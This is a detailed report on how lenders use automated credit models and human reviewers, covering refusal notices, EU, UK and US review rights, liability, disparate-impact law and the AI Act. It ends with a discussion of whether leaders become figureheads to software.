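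**Flagging uncertainty.** Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions. The system can withhold the prediction and leave the person to decide unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They prefer the flag, mainly on legal grounds. People with little credit history may get uncertain predictions more often, so withholding those predictions would expose them more to slow reviews and to differences between loan officers. Flags could also fall unevenly on different groups, and the paper reports no experiment showing that they improve decisions.

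How the lender defines uncertainty matters a great deal. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a default risk *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the predicted risk *p* is 50%. If the lender flags every applicant with entropy above 0.9, it flags risks from about 32% to 68%. But if it refuses applicants whose risk is above 10%, the close calls are those at 9% or 11%, whose entropy is only about 0.4 to 0.5. Reviewers would therefore see applicants the lender should clearly refuse instead of those it might have misjudged. A lender would do better to flag scores near its cut-off, or cases where two equally accurate models give different lending decisions.

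Chen and colleagues' results on peak hours suggest that workload matters, though they didn't vary it experimentally. Instead of checking all 1,000 refusals, the ten reviewers could spend the same 80 hours on 160 flagged cases, at 30 minutes each. If the flagged cases included 40 of the 80 errors, and the extra time let reviewers catch 60% of those, they would catch 24 errors instead of 6. But nobody would check the other 840 refusals, which would include the remaining 40 errors.

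**Making it possible to reverse a decision.** The slider experiment suggests that people use their judgment more when the system makes it easy. But professionals may sometimes use theirs even when the system makes it harder. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare workers were less likely to follow incorrect risk scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score.

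Reviewers also need an incentive to use that power well. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began evaluating its officers partly on the quality of approved loans, including their default rate. Chen and colleagues found that the officers then made better use of information the AI lacked, and that problems such as favouritism did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage.

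## Reasons and reviews a refused applicant can demand

A reviewer can correct a wrong refusal only if the case reaches them, and the applicant has the strongest reason to ask for a review. The applicant may also be the only person who knows that a missed payment on her file belongs to someone else. In the United States, a lender must give her its reasons but doesn't have to review her case. In the European Union, she can sometimes demand both reasons and a review, depending on the kind of loan and how much of the decision the lender left to software.

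### What a US lender must tell her

Suppose an online lender refuses a woman a $10,000 loan because the credit bureau put a stranger's late payments on her file. Under Regulation B, the lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application.

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule on what an adverse-action notice must contain. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the notice doesn't give the reasons, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to answer, so she could wait up to 120 days after applying to learn why it refused her.

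The lender must give the applicant its principal reasons for refusing her, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. It can't just write that she missed the qualifying score or failed its internal standards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, and the lender must name them even if their connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of her car. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently.

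When software and staff share the decision, the lender must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If the software's result falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and an officer then refuses the applicant, the lender must give reasons from both stages. The officer's reasons must relate to facts the officer actually reviewed, a requirement that is hard to satisfy if officers confirm refusals after a glance at the score.

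### Two valid notices for one refusal

The lender has some freedom in how it picks the main reasons. For a credit score, the CFPB's commentary allows it to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either the people who only just passed or everyone who applied.

Suppose the lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 200 points. More points mean lower risk.

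| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| Card balances | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 38 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 42 | 47 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 210 |

Compared with people who just passed, the refused applicant is furthest behind on length of credit history (20 points) and card balances (15). Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on late payments (25) and card balances (10). A lender that gives two reasons could send her either pair.

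The choice of method matters because the late payments aren't hers. Suppose a clean payment record is worth 90 points. Correcting the error would add 40 points and bring her to 200, enough for the loan. Under the first method, the lender wouldn't mention late payments, and she would probably conclude she needed to wait a few years and pay down her cards.

Acting on the reasons also doesn't guarantee approval. If she raised her points on both listed factors to the comparison group's average, she would have 195 points under either method, and the lender would still refuse her.

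With only four factors, a lender could simply list them all. A model with hundreds of inputs makes the selection unavoidable, and usually harder.

### Getting reasons out of a more complex model

A boosted-tree model doesn't give each fact a fixed number of points, so the lender needs another way to work out how much each fact contributed to the score. A common choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game.

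The lender starts with a baseline applicant and replaces that person's facts with the real applicant's, one at a time. It records how much the predicted risk changes at each step, repeats the exercise for every possible order, and averages the results. For fact *i* out of *n* facts, this gives

φᵢ = (1 / *n*!) Σ [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *f* is the model's predicted risk, *S* is the set of facts replaced before fact *i*, and the sum covers all *n*! orders.

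Suppose the baseline applicant has a long credit record, almost no balance on her credit card and a 4% risk. A short record alone would raise the risk to 5%, and a card near its limit alone would raise it to 6%. The real applicant has both, and the model estimates her risk at 15%.

If the lender replaces the record first, the record adds 1 percentage point and the card adds 10. If it replaces the card first, the card adds 2 and the record adds 9. The averages are 6 points for the card and 5 for the record, which add up to the 11-point difference. The full card is therefore the main reason, by 1 point.

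But if the model has three inputs that all measure card use, they might get about 2 points each. The short record would then come first, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The lender can avoid this by grouping related inputs, but someone has to decide which ones belong together.

At a 10% cut-off, she would get the loan if she fixed either problem. Paying down the card might take a month, while lengthening her record could take years. The Shapley values don't show that either change would be enough, or how long each might take.

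The CFPB's commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard methods, but gives no test of similarity. A lender using Shapley values therefore has to judge whether its reasons are close enough, and an applicant can't check that judgment without access to the model.

### The circulars on algorithms no longer stand

The CFPB twice told lenders how these rules applied to complex models. In 2022 it said that a lender could not use an algorithm that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. A second circular, in 2023, said that lenders often couldn't rely solely on the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). For example,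 if a model marks someone down because her bank balance often runs out, ticking "insufficient income" would misstate the reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were still withdrawn in April 2026, when the law firm Morgan Lewis updated its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

The withdrawal didn't change the regulation. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB didn't dispute the conclusions of the 67 documents it withdrew at once, but withdrew them because its new policy was generally not to issue guidance. The changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 also seem not to have changed the notice rules. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the three principal changes, which concern disparate impact, discouraging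 people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026. This is unconfirmed, and I would not rely on it. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page doesn't list the circular, although it may not list all guidance. The number and content closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two.

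A US lender that uses a complicated model must still give refused applicants accurate reasons. It may feel less pressure to do so because the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis.

### What she can do with the reasons

Regulation B gives the refused woman no right to a second decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more useful to her. It entitles her to a free copy of her credit report if she asks within 60 days of the notice. She can then dispute the late payments, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

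Under the same Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose it along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit checks are one of them. The CFPB's commentary treats this disclosure as separate from the lender's own reasons for refusing. That could help the woman in the scorecard example, because the score factors might include late payments even if the lender's reasons didn't.

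An applicant refused because of an error in her credit report has to persuade the bureau's investigator to remove it and then apply to the lender again, because the investigator can't approve the loan and the lender doesn't have to reconsider its refusal. By then, the car she wanted to buy may have been sold.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

EU law comes closer to giving a refused applicant a review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

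*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out the article's three exceptions. A lender can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if she explicitly consents. Under the first and third exceptions, the lender must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

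The right is fairly strong when it applies, because the person who intervenes works for the company that made the decision. But Article 22 doesn't specify what that person must examine, how long they must spend or when they must answer. A reviewer who looks at the same score and the same faulty file may well reach the same result, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The larger weakness is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An applicant can rarely tell whether the officer meets that standard.

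In the SCHUFA judgment, the court closed another way around the article by treating the score itself as the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score counts as the decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The court set no percentage for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score clearly relies on the score, but this is less obvious if it refuses 55. Applicants usually don't have these figures.

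The judgment also means the scoring company may have to review the case. SCHUFA can correct an entry and recalculate the score, which might be all the applicant needs. But it can't make the lender sign a contract, so she may face the same two-step process as an American who disputes her credit report.

### What a company must explain

The SCHUFA case left open how much the company had to tell the applicant. A later dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract settled the question.

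An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too weak. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough.

She got no further explanation, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. When she challenged this, another court appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. It also included scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated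 by the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer.

The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Sending her only the algorithm would not satisfy this duty, because that isn't a clear enough explanation.

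The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result. For the woman in the scorecard example, the lender could write, "With no late payments, you would have scored 200 and we would have approved the loan." That would be far more useful to her than "length of credit history", because it points to an error she can prove.

A company can still choose an unhelpful comparison. It could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a credit history ten years longer. The press release doesn't specify which change the company should pick, but if the company hid the factor most likely to contain an error, it would struggle to defend its explanation as a way of letting her challenge the decision.

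Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court said that a company must give information it claims is a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country can't make a rule that trade secrets always come first, as Austrian law had in effect done.

More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the one in Luxembourg, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case that far over a €10 phone contract.

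In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the situations in which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also confirm that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention but make automation easier to justify. Its adoption is unconfirmed, and the existing Article 22 applies unless Parliament and the member states agree to change it.

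### Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, goes further for ordinary loans. Its Article 18 covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The article doesn't contain the word "solely", so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal.

The applicant can ask the lender for human intervention, which entitles her to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It also lets her give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

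This right can change the outcome more directly than the others because the lender reviews its own decision and can approve the loan. She can also give the reviewer information the model lacked, such as proof that the late payments belong to someone else.

Article 18 lets a lender grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer can therefore correct the assessment, but can't approve someone out of pity if an accurate file shows a high risk. The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different reviewer from the employee who first refused the applicant, although national law may add such rules.

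The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by November 20, 2025. If a country is late, an applicant generally can't enforce Article 18 directly against a private lender and would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR in the meantime.

Mortgages fall under a separate law, the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014. Its Article 18 requires the lender to tell a refused applicant without delay and, where relevant, to say that the decision was based on automated processing. If the refusal resulted from a database check, the lender must also tell her what the check showed and which database it used. That could reveal the stranger's late payments, but the mortgage directive gives her no right to a human review. For a review, she again needs Article 22 of the GDPR, which may not apply because a person usually handles part of a mortgage application. Someone refused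 a €5,000 loan can therefore have a clearer right to a review than someone refused a €250,000 mortgage.

### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on February 5, 2026. They give companies more freedom to automate significant decisions, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

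A UK lender that decides on an application with "no meaningful human involvement" must give the applicant information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The word "meaningful" makes it harder for a lender to avoid these duties with a token signature, and the government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

California's rules on automated decisions define human involvement in more detail. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The leasing agent in the Arroyo case, who couldn't see the criminal record, would probably fail this test. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with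 the main duties.

If no such person is involved, a Californian can ask for an explanation and opt out of the automated decision. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

Although these rules list lending as a significant decision, they may do little for refused borrowers. California's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders collect under the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and that exemption covers most of what someone puts on a personal loan application. The rules may help refused tenants more, though another exemption covers much of the information in screening reports.

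The practical question under all these laws is what happens when a lender has an officer approve every refusal the software recommends.

| Law | Does the officer's signature remove the applicant's rights? | Can she demand a review? |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | No, the lender still owes her reasons | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, unless the signature is a token one or a bureau's score largely decides the case | Yes, if the article applies |
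| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No, if automated processing played a part | Yes |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Only if the officer's involvement is meaningful | Yes, if it isn't |
| California, from 2027 | Only if the officer understands, analyses and can change the result | An opt-out or appeal, but most loan data are exempt |

### How often a review changes the result

No one seems to have published figures on how many refused borrowers request a review under any of these laws, or how many refusals lenders reverse. Article 18 is too new to have produced a useful record. In the US, the CFPB has announced that it will stop publishing complaint narratives except where the law requires it, so outsiders will have less evidence there too.

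The number of people who request a review matters as much as the quality of the review. Suppose the lender that wrongly refuses 80 of 1,000 applicants gets 50 requests for review, including 12 from those 80. Ten reviewers with 80 hours between them could spend over an hour and a half on each case. If they catch three-quarters of the 12 errors, they reverse nine refusals, three more than they caught by rushing through all 1,000 cases. But the other 68 wrongly refused applicants never asked for a review.

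People who trust the lender, can't follow the refusal notice or need money this week are probably less likely to ask for a review. A lender could reach more of them by putting the most likely source of error at the top of the notice, with a link for uploading proof. It could then track whether the people it approved on review repaid their loans, which would give it evidence about applicants its model had rejected.

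## Who is liable when the decision is shared

In the earlier example, a woman's credit file contains a stranger's late payments. Her real default risk is 8%, but the model estimates it at 15%, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. She borrows $10,000 for a year from another lender at 23% interest instead of 15%, so the mistake costs her $800. Several parties contributed to the mistake.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it owes her under US law |
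|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | How it matches records to people | Her file, but not why the lender refused her | Reasonable procedures for accuracy, and an investigation if she disputes an entry |
| Model vendor | The formula and training data | How much late payments count, but not her case | Usually nothing directly |
| Lender | The cut-off, the choice of vendor, the review process | Her application and score, but perhaps not the formula | Accurate reasons and no discrimination |
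| Loan officer | Whether to confirm the refusal | What the screen shows | Usually nothing personally |
| Senior managers | Targets, staffing and the budget for testing | Monthly totals | Usually nothing personally |
| Regulator | Rules and examinations | What examiners ask to see | Nothing she can sue for |

She can sue the credit bureau under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but she has to prove that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable and that the false entry made her lose the loan. The company that reported the late payments is harder to sue. She can generally sue it only if she disputed the entry through the bureau and the company then failed to investigate it properly.

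The lender relied on the bureau's report in good faith. Nobody in the US has a right to a loan, so a lender that gives accurate reasons and doesn't discriminate can lawfully refuse someone who would have repaid. She will bear the $800 herself unless she can prove that the bureau was careless.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible only for outcomes they could foresee and control. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, sometimes nobody meets both conditions, because its makers can't predict what it will do and its operators can't control it.

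This only partly describes a credit model, because the lender can test the model, change the cut-off or switch it off. The difficulty is that the relevant knowledge is split between the vendor and the lender. The loan officer who reads the applicant's file doesn't know how heavily the model counts late payments, and the vendor's engineers, who do know, never see the file.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control. That person shields the technology and its owner from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, lost control. Much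 of the blame fell on them rather than on a design that left them to take over at the worst moment.

The loan officer with 4.8 minutes per case is in a similar position. If a refusal becomes a scandal, the lender can truthfully say that a trained employee reviewed it. Firing her would achieve little, because her replacement would have no more time to review each case.

But the idea can excuse too much. The officer deserves some of the blame if she had half an hour, saw that the late payments came from an address where the applicant had never lived, and had the authority to reverse the refusal.

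### Can the lender always answer for it?

One reply to Matthias is that the law can always hold the institution that uses the system responsible. The lender chose the model, set the cut-off and keeps the profit. Employers already pay for much of the harm their staff do at work, even when the managers did nothing wrong. A lender, unlike a borrower, can also negotiate a contract that makes the vendor share the cost.

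Holding the lender liable solves the problem of finding someone to pay, but the lender pays only if it broke a duty, and in this case it probably didn't. It also may not affect the people who made the important choices. A manager who earned a bonus by cutting review times may lose nothing if the company is fined three years later.

### What bank regulators expect

US bank regulators likewise stated in their June 2023 guidance on third parties that using a vendor doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. A bank that buys a discriminatory credit model therefore can't defend itself by blaming the seller.

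In April 2026 the three main bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies recommend that banks normally test a model before first using it, compare its predictions with what happens, and keep monitoring it. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts senior enough to get the model changed.

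The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to learn how a vendor designed its model and what data went into it, and to check that the model remains accurate, even if the vendor doesn't share its code or method.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that banks must still apply their general risk management to the excluded systems. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on these systems but had not done so as of July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

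The guidance also gives applicants little protection. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It doesn't cover online lenders that aren't banks. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which in practice mostly means losses to the bank.

Refusing the woman in the example costs the lender $400 in expected profit under the earlier one-year pricing formula. A thousand such refusals would cost $400,000, or about 0.001% of the assets of a $30 billion bank. The agencies also suggest measuring a model's importance by factors such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, which doesn't include refused loans. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and still never look for the good borrowers it turned away.

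Examiners can ask for more than is in the guidance. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, cites a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that examiners now ask banks about their AI vendors, human oversight and whether staff can shut a system down. But one of the same regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending exams, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A bank may therefore face more questions about who supervises its model and fewer about which groups the model harms.

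### The new rule on disparate impact

Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases this position on how the Supreme Court has read similar laws.

In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court relied partly on that phrase, which refers to results rather than motives. Employment law has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The CFPB reads that wording as a ban on intentional discrimination.

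The CFPB's position is hardest to reconcile with the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which also has no results-based phrase but under which the Court allowed disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation and relied on a 1979 case about school funding, in which nearby words in the statute did refer to effects. The Court also noted that the housing section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The CFPB finds no comparable exemption in the credit law, whose exemptions cover practices such as asking about marital status.

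Critics rely heavily on the law's history. When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, a Senate report explained that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited employment cases on disparate impact. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, relied on such reports when it added the effects test the next year. The CFPB answers that a committee report can't add something missing from the law.

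Critics also argue that some violations must be unintentional, because a clause on punitive damages requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. The CFPB thinks the clause may just distinguish degrees of intent. Neither reading does much to settle the dispute, because a lender can also break the Act by accident in other ways, such as sending a notice late.

The two sides also disagree about how the old rule affected lenders. The CFPB worries that lenders afraid of disparate-impact claims will either avoid new methods that could expand credit or take race into account when they design their policies, which might be unconstitutional. Critics object that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing their decisions by race. They add that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB answers that any such gap in the law is Congress's choice.

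Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, but that doesn't help a court decide what the Act means. Two federal appeals courts have held that the Act covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two others have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

### The lawsuit and what it can achieve

Two fair housing organisations and two fair lending consultancies sued the CFPB over its final Regulation B rule on May 27, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB skipped required procedures, and that its acting director's appointment was invalid. NCLC notes that they didn't ask the court to halt the rule temporarily.

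If a court struck down the rule because the CFPB had skipped a procedure, the CFPB could follow the procedure and issue the same rule again. Reissuing it would be much harder if the court held that the Act covers disparate impact.

A refused borrower can bring a disparate-impact claim without waiting for this case. The borrower can ask the judge to reject the CFPB's reading, because since a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges interpret laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's view. But the Act protects lenders that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns the rule, so a borrower refused after July 21 might get no money even if the judge agrees with them about the law.

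### What other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured by a home. It also covers loans for repairing or improving a home, as NCLC explains. The woman in the example might be able to bring such a claim if she wanted the $10,000 for a new roof, but not if she wanted it for a car.

HUD proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulations in January, but whether it has done so is unconfirmed. A repeal wouldn't end disparate-impact claims, because they rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. But courts would have to work out more of the details themselves, including what each side must prove.

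The Fair Housing Act also doesn't cover age, marital status or income from public assistance, all of which the credit law protects. If a mortgage model unintentionally penalised people living on disability benefits because of the source of their income, they might have to argue that it harmed them as disabled people instead.

Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the new rule, which it supports, to mainly affect credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans. For these products, borrowers' protection from discrimination now depends more on where they live. New Jersey's regulations explicitly apply disparate impact to lending, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may cover disparate impact too. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws cover unintentional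 effects.

A lender that uses one model nationwide may still test it to satisfy the strictest states. An industry group told the CFPB that lenders would have to keep checking the effects of neutral policies because of these other laws.

### Can anyone still challenge a miscalibrated model?

Suppose a model doesn't use sex and gives 1,000 women and 1,000 men the same range of scores. It overstates women's risk, as in the audit by Coots and colleagues. To make the effect easy to see, suppose women's real risk is four-fifths of the score and men's is six-fifths. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 10%.

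| Score | Applicants of each sex | Women's real risk | Men's real risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.3% | 600 | Below 6.7% | Below 10% | Approved |
| 8.3–10% | 100 | 6.7–8% | 10–12% | Approved |
| 10–12.5% | 200 | 8–10% | 12–15% | Refused |
| Above 12.5% | 100 | Above 10% | Above 15% | Refused |

The lender wrongly refuses 200 women and wrongly accepts 100 men. But it approves 700 applicants of each sex, so a court that compared only approval rates would see no harm to women.

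**Under the new Regulation B**, the women would have to show that someone designed or used the model as a proxy to disadvantage them. An honest calibration error doesn't meet that test. Even if the lender's analysts discover the error and managers keep the model because it makes money, that may not be enough. In a 1979 case about government hiring, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the effect on women, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same standard here, the women would need further evidence, such as emails showing that managers wanted fewer female borrowers.

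**Under the Fair Housing Act or a similar state law**, a claim over a mortgage model with this error would have a better chance. The women could ask the court to compare only applicants whose real risk was below 10%. The lender refused 200 of the 900 women in that group, or 22%, and none of the 600 men. But nobody can observe the real risk of people who never got a loan, so the women would need the lender's repayment records to show that female borrowers default less often than men with the same score.

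The lender would then argue that the score is necessary because it predicts default. The women would have to propose a less harmful alternative. They couldn't propose the simplest one, adding sex to the model, because that would be disparate treatment. They might show that using bank-statement data reduces the error. If no legal set of inputs reduces it, they would probably lose.

Black borrowers would instead have to show an unjustified gap in approvals or prices, because the audit found that the model understated their risk.

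### Massachusetts and Earnest

A state can investigate a model without waiting for a borrower to find the problem. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for unfair effects.

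If two graduates both earn $70,000 and have never missed a payment, but 4% of borrowers from the first one's college default and 12% from the second's do, a model that uses college default rates will give the second graduate a lower score because of what other people did. The rate may well predict default on average, so Earnest would have had an argument for using it. A test could have shown how much accuracy the model lost without it.

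The settlement required Earnest to test its models, keep written policies for them and report to the state. No court ruled on the allegations. The attorney general also relied on state consumer-protection law, so the change to Regulation B doesn't prevent Massachusetts from bringing similar cases.

A $2.5 million settlement may not persuade other lenders to test their models. If testing costs $200,000 a year and its only benefit is avoiding such a payment, it is worth the money only if a lender that doesn't test has more than an 8% chance each year of having to pay.

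### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Before a lender uses such a system, the developer must examine its data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The lender must assess how the system could affect applicants' fundamental rights before first using it, then monitor it and tell applicants that it is in use. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

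The Act also addresses the moral crumple zone. A lender must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A lender that gives an officer 4.8 minutes and no power to reverse a refusal has probably broken the law, and blaming her doesn't change that. But the Act sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, so it is less clear whether the lender has broken the law if she has the power but lacks the time.

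These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed them to December 2, 2027. The original Act also largely exempted high-risk systems already in use on the starting date until their design changed significantly. If the exemption now uses the later date, lenders have an extra 16 months to launch models that could remain exempt for years. Some simple scorecards may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

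Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they don't go to refused applicants. The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover software sold from December 9, 2026, don't compensate people for purely financial losses like the extra $800 in interest. An applicant may do better under the GDPR, which allows compensation if, for instance, a credit bureau causes her loss by breaking its duty to keep accurate data.

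### Which rules prevent wrong refusals

Lawsuits and fines can prevent harm if lenders expect to get caught. A refused applicant can see her credit file, so credit bureaus have some reason to fear claims over errors. But detecting that a model misjudges women in general takes data on thousands of borrowers, which she doesn't have. Disparate-impact law gave lenders a reason to look for such patterns before anyone sued. The new Regulation B removes much of that reason for loans not covered by the Fair Housing Act or stricter state laws. The CFPB agrees that the old rule changed how lenders designed their policies, but thinks it often made them worse.

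SR 26-2 calls for testing before a model goes into use, but the testing mainly protects the bank, and a bank faces no criticism simply for ignoring the guidance. The AI Act's text is stronger because its duties are binding and concern the people the model is used to judge. Its effect in practice will depend largely on whether authorities check how well reviewers catch errors or only whether the lender has the right documents.

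None of these rules requires a lender to find out how many of the people it refuses would have repaid. A regulator could require large lenders to approve a few applicants at random, as Monedo did, and report the results.

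## Whether leaders become figureheads

Liability laws are written on the assumption that someone at the top can still change what the software does. A bank's directors can order a new cut-off, and a minister can cancel a benefits system. Some writers expect this power to shrink until boards and governments mostly approve what software has already decided. The figurehead test, which applies to prime ministers as well as loan officers, is whether anything would change if someone who always agreed with the software took over.

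The argument that leaders are heading that way has six steps:

1. Software does a job better than people, or nearly as well and much more cheaply.
2. Organisations that don't use it lose out to rivals that do.
3. Leaders see only the options and information that software has already selected.
4. People who no longer do the work lose the skill to check it.
5. Rejecting the software's advice becomes costly for whoever does it.
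6. Leaders keep their titles, but outcomes no longer depend on them.

Leaders can become figureheads without anyone planning it. A bank may be acting sensibly at each step when it buys better software, learns to trust it and stops training underwriters.

### Harari's prime minister

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done much to popularise the idea. He imagines an algorithm that warns a prime minister of a coming financial crisis and tells her what to do, but can't explain why because no human brain could take in the data. She is still officially in charge, he says, but "actually it's the algorithm running the show."

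A political leader whom an algorithm advises on how to prevent a crisis is in a weaker position than a loan officer, who can at least phone an applicant's employer. Voters will blame her if she refuses the advice and the crisis comes. If she follows it and nothing happens, she won't know whether the advice prevented the crisis.

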